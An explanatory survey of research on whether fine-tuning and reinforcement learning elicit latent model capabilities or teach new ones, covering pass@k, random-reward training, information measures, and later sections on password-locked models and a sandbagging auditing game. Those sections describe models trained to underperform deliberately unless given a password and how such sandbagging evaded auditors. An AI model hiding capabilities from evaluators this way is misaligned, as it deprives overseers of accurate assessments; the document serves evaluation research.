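In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check decides which answers earn a reward. Nobody shows the model a solution, so training reinforces only answers the model produced itself. RLVR could still teach the model a new capability, rather than only elicit one it already has. A chess program that starts from random moves also learns only from its own attempts, and it ends up with strategies it didn't have before.

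Researchers try to settle the matter with a measure called pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%. If the untrained model reaches the correct answer in any of 256 attempts, training may only have made that answer more frequent.

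Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. They used mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and gave both versions the same prompts, without solved examples. The RLVR-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them.

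In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 2,000 competition problems and tested on 821 others. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved as training went on.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
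| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

A single attempt on a new problem became nearly three times as likely to succeed, while the share of new problems solved within 256 attempts fell by about 5 percentage points. Both can happen if training makes the model better at some problems and worse at others. For example, suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training raises one to 90% and lowers the other to zero. The average chance of solving a problem on a single attempt rises from 1% to 45%, but the average chance of solving it within 256 attempts falls from 92% to 50%.

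Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each version could solve. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the untrained 7B model solved 23 at least once and the trained one solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a sample of programming problems, the untrained model also solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved. They concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Distillation, by contrast, trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts, as one would expect if the stronger model had taught it something.

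Lucky guesses are a problem for this method. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. The researchers therefore removed the AIME problems that looked easy to guess and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest remaining ones. The untrained model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems with a clear verdict. Guessing probably doesn't explain most of the result, though the sample is small.

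### Replies to the sharpening view

Liu and colleagues disagreed in *ProRL* (2025), arguing that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve if it continues for long enough. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) questioned what a falling pass@256 means. It followed individual problems through training and found that some became solvable within 256 attempts while others stopped being solvable. The losses increasingly offset the gains, so the total did not show the gains.

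The same work then restricted training updates to problems the model had solved a given number of times in eight attempts. Updates from problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the untrained model's on difficult benchmarks, and updates from easier problems could lower it. This is good evidence against the claim that RLVR can never expand the range of problems a model can solve. It doesn't show that the newly solved problems were impossible before, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time.

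*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both sides. It finds that training leaves the model's internal representations largely unchanged and that the model relies on features it already has. As a result, it improves mostly on easy problems. Learning hard problems can extend the range of problems it can solve, but causes it to forget some easy ones. On unfamiliar kinds of task, where it forgets little, pass@k can rise. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly attributes the improvement to changes in the final output rather than in the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both findings favor the mechanism account, although the second concerns only one kind of internal signal.

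Problems that the base model could solve but the trained model cannot matter to evaluators because a determined user can make many attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting these problems as well as the final score. Its evidence comes from one model family and two mathematics benchmarks, but it implies that a fine-tuned copy can score higher than the deployed model and still fail dangerous tasks that the deployed model would complete on the two-hundredth attempt.

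### Training on random rewards

One experiment suggests that much of the gain from reinforcement learning can be elicitation. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards and by 24.1 when only wrong answers were rewarded. Correct rewards added 29.1 points, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they can't have taught the model mathematics.

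Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to a behavior the model already had. According to a summary of *Spurious Rewards*, the model wrote out its reasoning as Python code, without running it, on 65% of problems before training and more than 90% afterwards. Qwen2.5-Math models are more accurate when they reason this way. Llama and OLMo models, which either don't reason in code or do worse when they do, improved little or declined.

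Random rewards could strengthen a habit because the training algorithm caps how far one update can raise a token's probability, in proportion to its current probability. With a cap of 20%, a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. The cap therefore restrains increases in rare choices more than in common ones, and over many random updates this can push the model towards what it already does.

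Others suspect memorization. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems presumed to be new to the Qwen models. That removes one source of contamination, but the models may still have memorized the test problems.

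A third group of researchers also reports gains in other model families, and calculates that the cap's effect is too small to explain them. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the experiments used different models, prompts and caps.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) went further and replaced the training problems with random tokens. One group of prompts kept an instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. An OLMo-2 model trained on these prompts with random rewards went from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on unseen real problems. The outcome was very different without the instruction. The training contained neither a real problem nor a useful reward, so the model must have relied on abilities it already had. Some of the 48-point gain may still reflect the answer format, which the instruction spelled out.

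Prompting the base model with a few solved examples takes less compute than training it and can be done first. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning from reinforcement learning should at least beat this baseline. If the prompted base model does as well as the trained one, it already has the capability under the prompting account.

### How far the difference is one of degree

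*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by two thresholds on a model's chance of solving a problem. Below a tiny value ε, success is practically impossible, and above a larger value δ, it is reliable. Moving a problem from below ε to above δ looks like teaching. Many disputed cases lie between the thresholds, where the solution isn't new to the model but the model can't produce it reliably.

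The lower threshold is also hard to observe. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its chance of success could still be as high as about 1%. Ruling out a one-in-10,000 chance with 95% confidence would take around 30,000 failures in a row. Sampling the original model more times can therefore show that some apparent teaching was elicitation, but at some point the distinction stops being useful. A thief who can check answers automatically might be able to make 30,000 attempts, but a customer who must read every answer couldn't.

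An evaluator could apply this to the programming assistant, whose score rose from 20 to 60, by running the deployed model 256 times on each of the 40 newly solved programs. She would first have to make the test harder to guess. In a 50-line program, a random guess finds the faulty line 2% of the time, so 256 guesses would find it more than 99% of the time. Requiring the model to write an input that triggers the flaw would make a lucky success much less likely. If the deployed model did this at least once for 35 of the 40 programs, most of the uplift would be greater reliability at something it could already do. A customer who asks it only once per program would still see a score close to 20.

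The extreme cases are still easy to classify. Removing a refusal is elicitation on any of the four accounts. At the other extreme, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's training data ended. The model could only guess which song people streamed most that year, so a copy that answers reliably after training on the events has learned something new. Most skills that worry evaluators are harder to classify, because a model can work out part of a method from its earlier training and get the rest from the fine-tuning examples.

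## Measuring how much information fine-tuning adds

A fine-tuned model can get part of a method from its earlier training and the rest from the fine-tuning examples. An evaluator would then like to know how much the examples contributed. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure this, usually in bits. All of them build on the information account, according to which eliciting a capability takes little new information and teaching one takes much more.

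### Training only a few parameters

One approach is to limit how many of a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, fine-tuning can change. Large models have billions of parameters, and full fine-tuning can adjust all of them. If a model improves almost as much when fine-tuning can adjust only a few, then fine-tuning can't have added much information.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports how much of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned copy can be recovered by training a small, random subset of parameters. If full fine-tuning raises a score from 20 to 60, for example, an update that reaches 40 recovers half the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fits the relationship between the number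 of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered. This pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

A parameter stored in 32 bits can hold at most 32 bits of information, so 100 of them can hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, which is about 70 words of English text. A general method for solving mathematics problems would hardly fit in that space unless the model already contained most of it.

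However, 50% was the best case, and a model might recover much of a gap just by learning the answer format. The study also describes its method only as a "potential route" to distinguishing elicitation from teaching.

The number of parameters is a loose measure of information, because an update can use many parameters and carry few bits. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1 were enough to bring out substantial reasoning performance in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. An adapter with about 0.03% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning also improved performance substantially. But that adapter still has about 10 million parameters, which could store far more information than 29 solutions contain. Measuring how much information the model gains from its training data should therefore give a tighter estimate.

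### Loss as the length of a message

Excess description length (EDL) measures how much information fine-tuning adds, in bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) derives it from a connection between prediction and compression.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. If it gives the correct answer probability p, its loss on that example is −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/2 means a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/16 means 4 bits. The loss is also the number of bits it takes to send the correct answer to someone who has the same model, using a code that gives more likely answers shorter descriptions.

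Suppose Alice has a set of questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. They have identical copies of a model and have agreed on exactly how to train it. Alice wants Bob to end up with the trained model, but sending him billions of weights would take a very long message, so she sends the answers instead. She encodes the first answer using the model's predictions, and Bob decodes it with his copy. Both then train on that answer, which keeps their copies identical, and Alice encodes the next answer with the updated model. Statisticians call this prequential coding, short for predictive sequential coding. The length of Alice's message is the sum of the model's losses on each example just before training on it.

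Some of that message never becomes useful knowledge. Even the trained model can't predict every answer perfectly, perhaps because a question has several acceptable answers. Its average loss on new examples, the test loss, shows how many bits per answer it still needs. EDL subtracts this remainder:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the trained model's test loss. The result estimates how much information the model learned that helps it with new examples.

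The sum covers only the first pass through the data, because after that Bob already has all the answers. Further passes can still increase EDL if they lower the test loss. An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss the model could reach instead of the loss it did reach. Evaluators rarely know that lowest loss, but they can calculate EDL from a training log and a set of held-out examples.

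### A calculation with eight examples

Two hypothetical models each train on eight examples. Both start with a loss of 4 bits and finish with a test loss of 1 bit.

| | Loss before training on each example | Sum | 8 × test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 11 | 8 | 3 bits |
| Teaching | 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 23 | 8 | 15 bits |

The first model needed one example to raise its probability of the correct answer from 1/16 to 1/2, and the second needed six. An evaluator who looked only at the start and the end would see the same improvement in both.

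The two models also differ in how their EDL changes with the amount of data. If training stops after two examples, the first model has a test loss of 1, so its EDL is 4 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 3 bits. The second model still has a test loss of 4, because the two answers it has seen don't help it predict a third, so its EDL is 4 + 4 − 2 × 4 = 0 bits.

As the dataset grows from two examples to eight, EDL per example therefore falls from 1.5 to 0.375 bits in elicitation and rises from 0 to 1.875 bits in teaching. Donoway and colleagues expect this pattern in general. Each additional example gives less information to a model that already has the capability, but can become more useful for a while as a model that lacks it learns to combine the parts of the skill. An evaluator can check which pattern applies by training separate copies of the model on datasets of increasing size.

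### What EDL counts as learning

Donoway and colleagues show how EDL behaves in several simplified cases. In one, the "correct" answers are chosen at random. Suppose each question has 16 possible answers. The model may memorize all the training answers, but encoding each new one still takes 4 bits, and so does encoding each test answer. EDL is then 4n − 4n = 0, however long training lasts. Evaluators can therefore check their calculations by shuffling the answers in a real dataset, which should bring EDL close to zero. EDL can be negative if training makes the model worse on new examples.

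A single example can also produce a large uplift. If a model must sort lists of words by one of eight equally likely rules, and each rule gives a different order, the first correct answer takes 3 bits to encode. Once the model has learned the rule from that answer, later answers take no more bits. EDL is therefore 3 bits whether the evaluator provides one example or 1,000, even though the model now sorts every list correctly.

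A yes-or-no answer can provide more than one bit if it is surprising. If only one of the eight rules implies "yes" for some question, a "yes" provides 3 bits and identifies the correct rule. A "no" provides much less, and the average over both answers can't exceed one bit.

EDL is an average over the kinds of example in the data, so a model could master a rare dangerous task while barely changing the overall figure. If a model learns a rule that saves 5 bits per example but applies to only 1% of examples, the average loss falls by 0.05 bits. An evaluator worried about one task should calculate EDL for that task separately.

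Many skills have several parts. In the programming example, the model might need to recognize a dozen kinds of security flaw. Suppose it learns to recognize each kind from a single example, and all the kinds are equally common. If there are K kinds and learning one lowers the loss on it by Δ bits, then approximately

EDL / n = (KΔ / n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)].

This quantity rises while the examples are still introducing new kinds of flaw, peaks at about 1.79 examples per kind, and then falls as the examples become repetitive. For 12 kinds, the peak comes at about 21 examples, which cover about 83% of the kinds on average. Covering all 12 takes about 37 examples on average.

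If Δ is 3 bits, EDL per example is about 0.48 bits with 5 examples, 0.73 with 10, 0.89 with 20, 0.36 with 100 and 0.02 with 2,000. An evaluator who compared only 100 examples with 2,000 would see a steep fall and might conclude that she had elicited the skill, although the model had learned every kind of flaw from scratch. To see the earlier rise, she would have to train copies of the model on very small datasets.

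Learning the answer format can mislead her in the same direction. Knowing the format helps on new examples too, so it counts towards EDL, and a model usually learns it quickly. EDL per example may therefore start high, fall as the model learns to write a bare line number, and rise again when it starts learning to find flaws. Donoway and colleagues recommend calculating the loss only on the part of the output that contains the answer. Another option is to explain the format in the prompt, with instructions or solved examples.

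### Tests on language models

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It finds that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level of performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit much of the performance a model could achieve.

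Donoway and colleagues preview experiments on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and the one-billion-parameter TinyStories-1B. As the amount of data grew, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching. When the researchers shuffled the answers, EDL dropped to nearly zero.

To test whether these patterns depend on what a model already knows, the researchers also taught the model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol, before training it on a task that had shown the teaching pattern. The task then showed the elicitation pattern, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is better evidence than the curves alone because the researchers had taught the model the skill and didn't have to infer its presence from the curves.

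But a freshly taught arithmetic skill may be unusually easy to bring out. If a model's skill is tied to one format, as GPT-3.5's chess may have been, bringing it out in another format could take a lot of training. EDL might then be high even though the model already had the skill.

The experiments also measured how many bits per trainable parameter an adapter can take in before it does worse than full fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues put this threshold at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. If eliciting a skill adds 1,000 bits, an adapter would need about 10,000 to 100,000 parameters to match full fine-tuning. If teaching a skill takes a million bits, it would need up to about a million parameters.

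Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The teaching threshold is of the same order of magnitude, so adapters may be running out of storage capacity during teaching. In elicitation, they fall behind long before they reach that limit, which suggests a different cause. Donoway and colleagues link the gap to how much each kind of training has to store, but consider the theoretical explanation and the exact thresholds open questions.

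### The shortest program that reaches a score

EDL applies to fine-tuning, but an evaluator may also get a higher score with a better prompt. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put both on one scale. To make the superficial alignment hypothesis precise, they define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score when it has access to the model's weights:

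C(T_δ | θ) = the smallest length of any program P for which score(P, θ) ≥ δ

Suppose a 4,000-bit program gets a model with weights θ to a target score δ of 70% on a task T. The complexity of reaching 70% on that task with that model is then at most 4,000 bits. Reaching 90% might take a much longer program, so a complexity figure always needs a target score.

No general procedure can find the shortest program, so the researchers wrote programs in Python and looked for short ones that worked well. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, which they placed before each question. Others contained compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before answering. A third group contained the weights of an adapter that the researchers had already trained. Prompts generally did best among the shortest programs, training examples among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest.

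On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and longer programs did little better. In translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a scale that compares translations with human ones. These programs are far too short to contain a course in arithmetic or French, so most of the knowledge must have come from the model. Some of the improvement may still reflect a clearer answer format.

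Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models at three stages of development. With randomly initialized weights, Olmo3 7B never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, whatever program they used. After pre-training, it could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes). For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, scores on the same problems kept rising until the program was about 6.2 gigabytes long. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little difference for either model. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8%.

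The researchers see this as a measure of how far post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach. But the developers of both models had included the GSM8K training data in post-training, which the researchers acknowledge could explain part of the effect. If a developer teaches a skill during post-training, an evaluator will need to add little information to elicit it from the finished model, but may need to add much more if she starts from the pre-trained model. An evaluator who wants to know whether her own fine-tuning taught a product something new should start from the version customers use.

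The framework also helps answer Raghavendra and colleagues' objection that accuracy keeps rising as a model trains on more examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that reaching a moderate score may take little new information, while reaching a very high one takes much more. On this view, a single fine-tuning run can begin mostly as elicitation and later become teaching.

### Where the measures disagree

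A lower loss doesn't always mean a higher score. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that training Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters lowered their loss on held-out examples, but their reasoning scores rose only slightly or fell. EDL could record useful learning in such a case, because the models got better at predicting the text of a solution. Task complexity would register little or no progress, because it depends on the score.

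The prompting account and task complexity also differ on long prompts. Under the prompting account, a model has a capability even if it needs a 200-page manual in its prompt, but task complexity counts the manual as part of the program. Even compressed, the manual might add half a million bits, so the model would appear to need a great deal of new information.

A short program can also take a lot of data and computing power to find, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the size of the finished program. An evaluator might test prompts on 100,000 solved problems before finding one that takes up 500 bytes. Anyone who obtains that prompt can use it immediately, but discovering it independently is much harder.

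The researchers' programs can use any Python library without adding to their length. This makes sense for the code that runs a language model, but a short program could also play chess well by calling a chess library and ignoring the model. To rule this out, an evaluator would have to know how long the program must be without the model. The researchers define a model's information about a task as C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), the length of the shortest program that works without the model minus the length of the shortest one that works with it. They can't measure this difference directly, because the first length is very hard to estimate.

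EDL doesn't show how a model improved. Donoway and colleagues point out that better predictions may come from understanding, pattern matching or memorization. If the held-out test contains near-copies of the training examples, memorized answers will lower the test loss and count as useful learning. If the model memorized the answers in pre-training, EDL can be as low as it would be if fine-tuning had brought out a hidden skill.

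### Limits on using them in an evaluation

EDL depends on how the evaluator trains the model. Suppose she trains the first model in the eight-example calculation much more cautiously, and its losses fall slowly: 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1, 1. If the test loss still ends at 1, EDL is 10.5 bits instead of 3, even though the model started with the same knowledge. A poorly chosen learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights, can therefore make elicitation look like teaching. Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same training procedure for every model or task in a comparison. EDL also varies with the examples and their order, so a figure from a small dataset needs a margin of error.

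So far, the theory of EDL covers only supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, Alice has no fixed list of answers to send, and Donoway and colleagues say that extending EDL to it needs further work. This is a serious gap, since reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers improve reasoning models.

The parameter study and task complexity give only upper bounds on the information a task requires. If 100 parameters or a 500-byte program are enough, the task needs no more than that. But a large update doesn't show that the task needs a large one, because the evaluator may have missed a smaller one. For example, Chen and colleagues adjusted only a model's output layer and concluded from the poor results that fine-tuning for reasoning tasks such as GSM8K adds more than superficial knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues later found other programs that were shorter and scored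 higher. These measures can therefore support a claim that fine-tuning elicited a capability much better than a claim that it taught one.

It is unclear how many bits separate eliciting a capability from creating one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to choose a program length and a score that would mark an adaptation as superficial, so they report the whole curve. Evaluators can learn more from the patterns in EDL than from a single total, but a skill that is partly present may produce a mixed curve.

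*Bits That Count* suggests using EDL to identify which capabilities of a deployed model someone could easily unlock, and to design better safety evaluations. Three of the four researchers who developed the theory work at Anthropic, so at least one leading developer has expertise in it. But the experiments in their preview use models with at most 14 billion parameters and cover arithmetic and reasoning, so they are limited evidence of how EDL would behave for a frontier model's skills in biology or cyberattacks.

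Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using task complexity to decide whether to publish a model's weights. If the weights contain little information about a dangerous task, publishing them doesn't make the task much easier. Since nobody can yet estimate the length of the shortest program without a model, a developer could compare its new model with existing open models, as OpenAI did with test scores for gpt-oss. If the shortest program it can find for a dangerous task is 10 kilobytes with the new weights and 10 megabytes with the best existing ones, the release may make the task much easier. The comparison is fair only if the developer searches equally hard for short programs with both models.

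## Experiments on models whose hidden capability is known

Evaluators rarely know what a model could do before they trained it, so they can't check whether an elicitation method recovered all of a hidden capability, missed part of it or added to it. Researchers get around this by training models to hide a capability unless they are given a password. The model's score with the password gives a rough estimate of the hidden capability.

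### How to build a password-locked model

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) collected answers to the same problems from a strong model and a much weaker one. They then fine-tuned the strong model on both sets of answers, so that it learned to give the strong answer when the prompt contained a password and the weak answer otherwise. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Most of the examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, such as a chess opening or a remark about swordfish, so that the model would give strong answers only when it saw the right one.

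The researchers can then try to bring out the hidden skill without the password. Suppose a locked model solves 10% of a set of problems by default and 50% with the password. An elicitation method that gets it to 45% has recovered 35 of the 40 hidden percentage points. If a method gets it to 60%, the extra 10 points need another explanation.

The password must not itself help with the task, the way a French–English dictionary in the prompt would help with translation. A sentence about a special problem clearly meets this requirement.

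However, the password score relies on the assumptions that locking leaves the strong model's ability intact and that the strong model was already performing as well as it could. Greenblatt and colleagues addressed the second assumption by training for high performance on each task before or during the locking, so their password scores left little room for improvement.

### How few demonstrations it takes

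Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about 7 billion parameters on four realistic tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. In most cases the model learned to imitate Pythia-1B, a much smaller model. A fifth task used tiny models and artificial problems.

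On tasks that called for long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a whole written solution is harder to memorize than a multiple-choice answer and gives the model more information. A correct choice among four options supplies at most two bits on average.

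Training on one subject also tended to unlock others, even when each subject had its own password. Evaluators who can't produce demonstrations of the most dangerous tasks may therefore be able to train on other tasks instead, but a later experiment found a model in which unlocking did not generalize this way.

The method worked less well with poor demonstrations. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their password scores, however many answers they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's test of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Good demonstrations could also be less effective if the model couldn't imitate them well. On the task of explaining mistakes in code, training on the reference explanations left models far below their password scores, while training on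 explanations from the strong model used in the locking closed the gap.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to judge answers but no demonstrations. In one version, the researchers had the model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the 64 best attempts, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did much worse in mathematics, because a model imitating Pythia-1B almost never produced a correct solution to reward. The same failure, which Barnes had described, occurred with a model locked into producing random tokens.

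As a sanity check, the researchers also fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's answers. This should have taught them nothing new, but scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Training can apparently disturb a lock whatever the examples contain. The effect was small and strongest after much longer training, so it explains little of the main result, but it is a reason to be careful about attributing an uplift to the content of the demonstrations.

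A lock added by fine-tuning might also be unusually easy to remove. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with 18 million parameters from scratch to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers. Models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later, though a modest number of examples was still enough.

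### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) added a type of model whose capability is harder to recover. This type is made with circuit-breaking, a method developed to stop harmful answers by disrupting the internal activity that leads to them. Here, the disruption hides a skill unless the password is present.

The experiments compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering as ways to recover the hidden capability. Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the capability of both password-locked and circuit-broken models, but steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Combining techniques seemed to help. *The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access it requires.

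Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) reused these two types of model in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* and got a less encouraging result. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly with five solved examples in its prompt, and after fine-tuning on a few demonstrations. The fine-tuning figures are averages over five runs, with the spread between runs.

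| Model | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning an adapter | Fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8 | 39.2 ± 11.9 | 28.2 ± 17.1 |
| Password-locked, instruction-tuned | 51.4 | 21.5 ± 11.0 | 17.8 ± 4.2 |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8 | 55.2 ± 5.2 | 58.4 ± 2.3 |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned | 28.1 | 34.0 ± 10.6 | 29.4 ± 10.7 |

An evaluator who had only fine-tuned the password-locked models would have missed much of what a simple prompt brought out, and one who had only prompted the circuit-broken base model would have missed much of what fine-tuning brought out. These results probably differ from the 2024 results partly because Niyigaba and colleagues worked mainly with multiple-choice tests, the one kind of task for which Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds of demonstrations. Because results varied widely between runs, one failed attempt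 at fine-tuning is poor evidence that a capability is missing.

### Two teams and five models

In all these experiments, the researchers knew from the start that the models were locked. A real evaluator doesn't know whether a model is hiding anything, and has to judge whether an uplift has an innocent cause. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic, recreated this situation.

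A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose five tests. Some models were sandbaggers, which had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when given their password. The others were benign and could score no more than 5 points below the models they came from on the tests that counted. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had trained the models. It could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a reference model it knew to be harmless. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

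The red team first practised on an easier trial game, in which the blue team accused none of three unmodified benign models. For the real game, the red team gave some models odd but harmless behaviours to attract suspicion. The last two columns show the probability of sandbagging that the blue team assigned in each phase.

| Model | Made from | What the red team did | Sandbagging? | Phase one | Phase two |
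|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Llama 3.3 70B | Trained it to imitate Llama 3.1 8B unless given a password | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Llama 3.3 70B | Trained it to fail at hacking tasks, and to overuse double negatives | Yes, on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Devstral Small | Trained it to overuse double negatives and repeat answer options | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Mistral Large | Trained it to switch languages now and then | No | 91% | 49% |
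| Yew | Llama 3.1 8B | Added 300 layers that do nothing, making it look like a far larger model | No | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried different prompts, and used probes, which are simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only Oak correctly, and reported that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because they were the kind a real, weaker model makes. Changing the prompts helped little because benign models often improved as much as sandbaggers, sometimes in response to irrelevant text. The probes flagged Cedar, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on the result.

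Phase two gave the blue team 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune. The team correctly judged that Cedar was hiding capability and Maple was not, but it lowered its estimate for Oak too far and ended with two of five correct. It ran out of time to train any model on the hacking test, or to train Yew at all. Taylor and colleagues finished these runs after the game.

### Training on a single demonstration

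For each test, the blue team picked one transcript in which a stronger Claude model solved a problem that was difficult for models like the one being tested. The team fine-tuned the tested model repeatedly on that transcript and measured its score during training. It used only one example because it expected benign models to gain less from one example than from a larger set.

This training raised both sandbaggers above their full hidden performance. Cedar always scored higher after training than it did with its password. Its result is fairly easy to interpret because the password restored it to about the level of the original Llama model, scoring 58% against 56% on Intercode CTF, the hacking test, and 90% against 89% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. The lock had evidently done little lasting damage, so the extra gain wasn't just a repair. But the original Llama may have been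 performing below its best under the standard prompt, in which case training could have elicited capability that the password never hid.

The overshoot was much larger for Oak. In the hacking test, a model uses software tools to find a hidden piece of text in a computer system. Oak solved 28% of the 78 challenges by default and 41% with its password, a gain of 13 points. Training on one demonstration raised the default score by about 35 points, to roughly 63%. An auditor who attributed that whole gain to sandbagging would have overstated the sandbagging almost threefold.

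Training did not necessarily teach Oak the other 22 points. The original Llama scored 56%, so Oak's password failed to restore 15 points that the model had before the red team changed it. The demonstration may have brought these back, either by drawing out a skill Oak still had or by teaching it again. The remaining 7 points or so above the original model's score amount to five or six challenges and could easily be chance.

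Oak often formatted its tool calls slightly wrong, so the software rejected them. One correct transcript is enough to show the right format. The red team noted that software that tolerated such errors better might have eliminated the gap between the locked and unlocked scores. Much of Oak's uplift may therefore have little to do with hacking skill.

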